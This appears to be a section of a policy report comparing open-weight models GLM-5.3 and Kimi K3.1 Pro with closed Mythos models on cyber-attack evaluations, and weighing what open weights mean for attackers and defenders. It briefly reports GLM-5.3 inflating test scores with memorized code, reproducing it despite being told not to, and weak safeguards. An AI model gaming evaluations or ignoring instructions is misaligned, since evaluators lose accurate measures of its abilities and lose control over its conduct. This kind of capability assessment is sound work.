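- Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's figures for a timed test of exploit writing. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, completed 181 and 247. The test appears to be ExploitGym, since 247 of its 869 revised tasks is the 28.4% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had exploited 157 vulnerabilities in two hours on the stricter count, half as many again as GLM-5.3.
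- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, its best result for any open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3.

Irregular also found that memorization may inflate scores on open-source software. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when told not to. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed, but this won't help it with software that wasn't in its training data. Irregular has observed the same behavior in closed models, so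 their scores may be inflated too.

Together, the results put GLM-5.3 close behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic's narrower claim that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits without help is well supported, including by independent evidence from Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox. Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and warning about a cheaper rival that anyone can download may help it keep customers and win support for restrictions. A comparable model also makes its decision to give defenders a head start look wise. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.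 The test results matter more than either company's opinion, and two government institutes with no competing product measured similar scores.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 16 October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days later and published the weights in November.

In December, UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new open-weight model, with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

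| Network | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small, hardened company network | 3 of 10 complete attacks | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one vulnerable website exposed | 1 of 10 | None of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Inside a network with no planted route | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost around $42 each, and the model refused none of the tasks. It appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The gap is somewhat longer if measured to November, when people could download the model.

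Ten attempts per network are too few to rule out a modest difference between the models. The results from the third network are even less useful for comparing them, because both models failed every time. A model with a 20% chance of success would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, so these failures don't show that either model is incapable of succeeding there. The first two networks had planted routes, and none of the three had active defenders.

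Faisal also notes that UK AISI didn't test exploit development in this comparison. Kimi K3 had been much further behind on that skill than its one complete attack in July suggested, and the same could be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the newer model's offensive cyber ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The reduction might have affected exploit writing more than the skills these networks test. Measuring its effect would require comparing the model with a version that didn't have the reduction.

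Even if GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview, the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the more capable Mythos 5 at attacking networks by November, the earliest month in Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic was therefore right to expect such models soon, and if anything expected them too late.

A small change in the lag now matters less than the level of ability that reaches the public. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which completed Zero Energy on every finished run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. UK AISI expects today's leading abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. It warned in July that the past lag can't be used to predict whether open developers can copy the largest jumps, and the results on Zero Energy show that they had not copied this one as of December.

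### What open weights offer defenders

Open-weight models also help the people that restricted releases are meant to protect. A company can run one on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send private source code to a model provider. It can also adapt the model to its own software and pay only for computing. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3 to search code for vulnerabilities. Volunteer maintainers who can't get into an American company's programme for approved defenders can use an open-weight model without needing approval.

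Open-weight models can't be recalled, which is an advantage for these users. The US government took away two Anthropic models in June, but nobody can take away a model that a hospital has already installed on its own servers, or change how it behaves without warning. Some safety research, including work at UK AISI, also requires the weights.

The disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack, so a weaker model they can run themselves matters more than a stronger one they can't get. This fits the evidence that most attackers still rely on old flaws and ordinary tools. But defenders can run the same model on their own code first, and they know which systems they have. They are at a disadvantage afterwards, when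 they have to get fixes to users.

An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on improving security instead. The shrinking gap is a reason to prepare for models that anyone can run, but a few months' delay is still valuable to anyone who uses the time to fix software.

### What defenders did with the head start

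Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before those weights were public, and some had started using it a few weeks before the announcement. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

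The number of fixes that reached users would be a better measure of protection, and many open-source projects had fallen far behind on fixing flaws. In Epoch AI's tests, even Firefox remained vulnerable to GLM-5.3 after Mozilla had fixed 271 of the flaws. The earlier fixes may still have made those attacks slower or more expensive. Running GLM-5.3 against Firefox as it stood before April would show whether they did.

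In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) argued that the head start was "disappearing faster than expected" because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Another company had built such a model within weeks, but the public could use GPT-5.5 only with OpenAI's filters in place, so its release did not give every attacker the same capabilities.

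Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview would have ended the head start early for whoever obtained it, and how much that mattered would have depended on how they used the model. They could have used it only until Anthropic closed the account. A leak of the weights would have been far more serious because it would have ended the head start for everyone at once, as the release of GLM-5.3 largely did in August.
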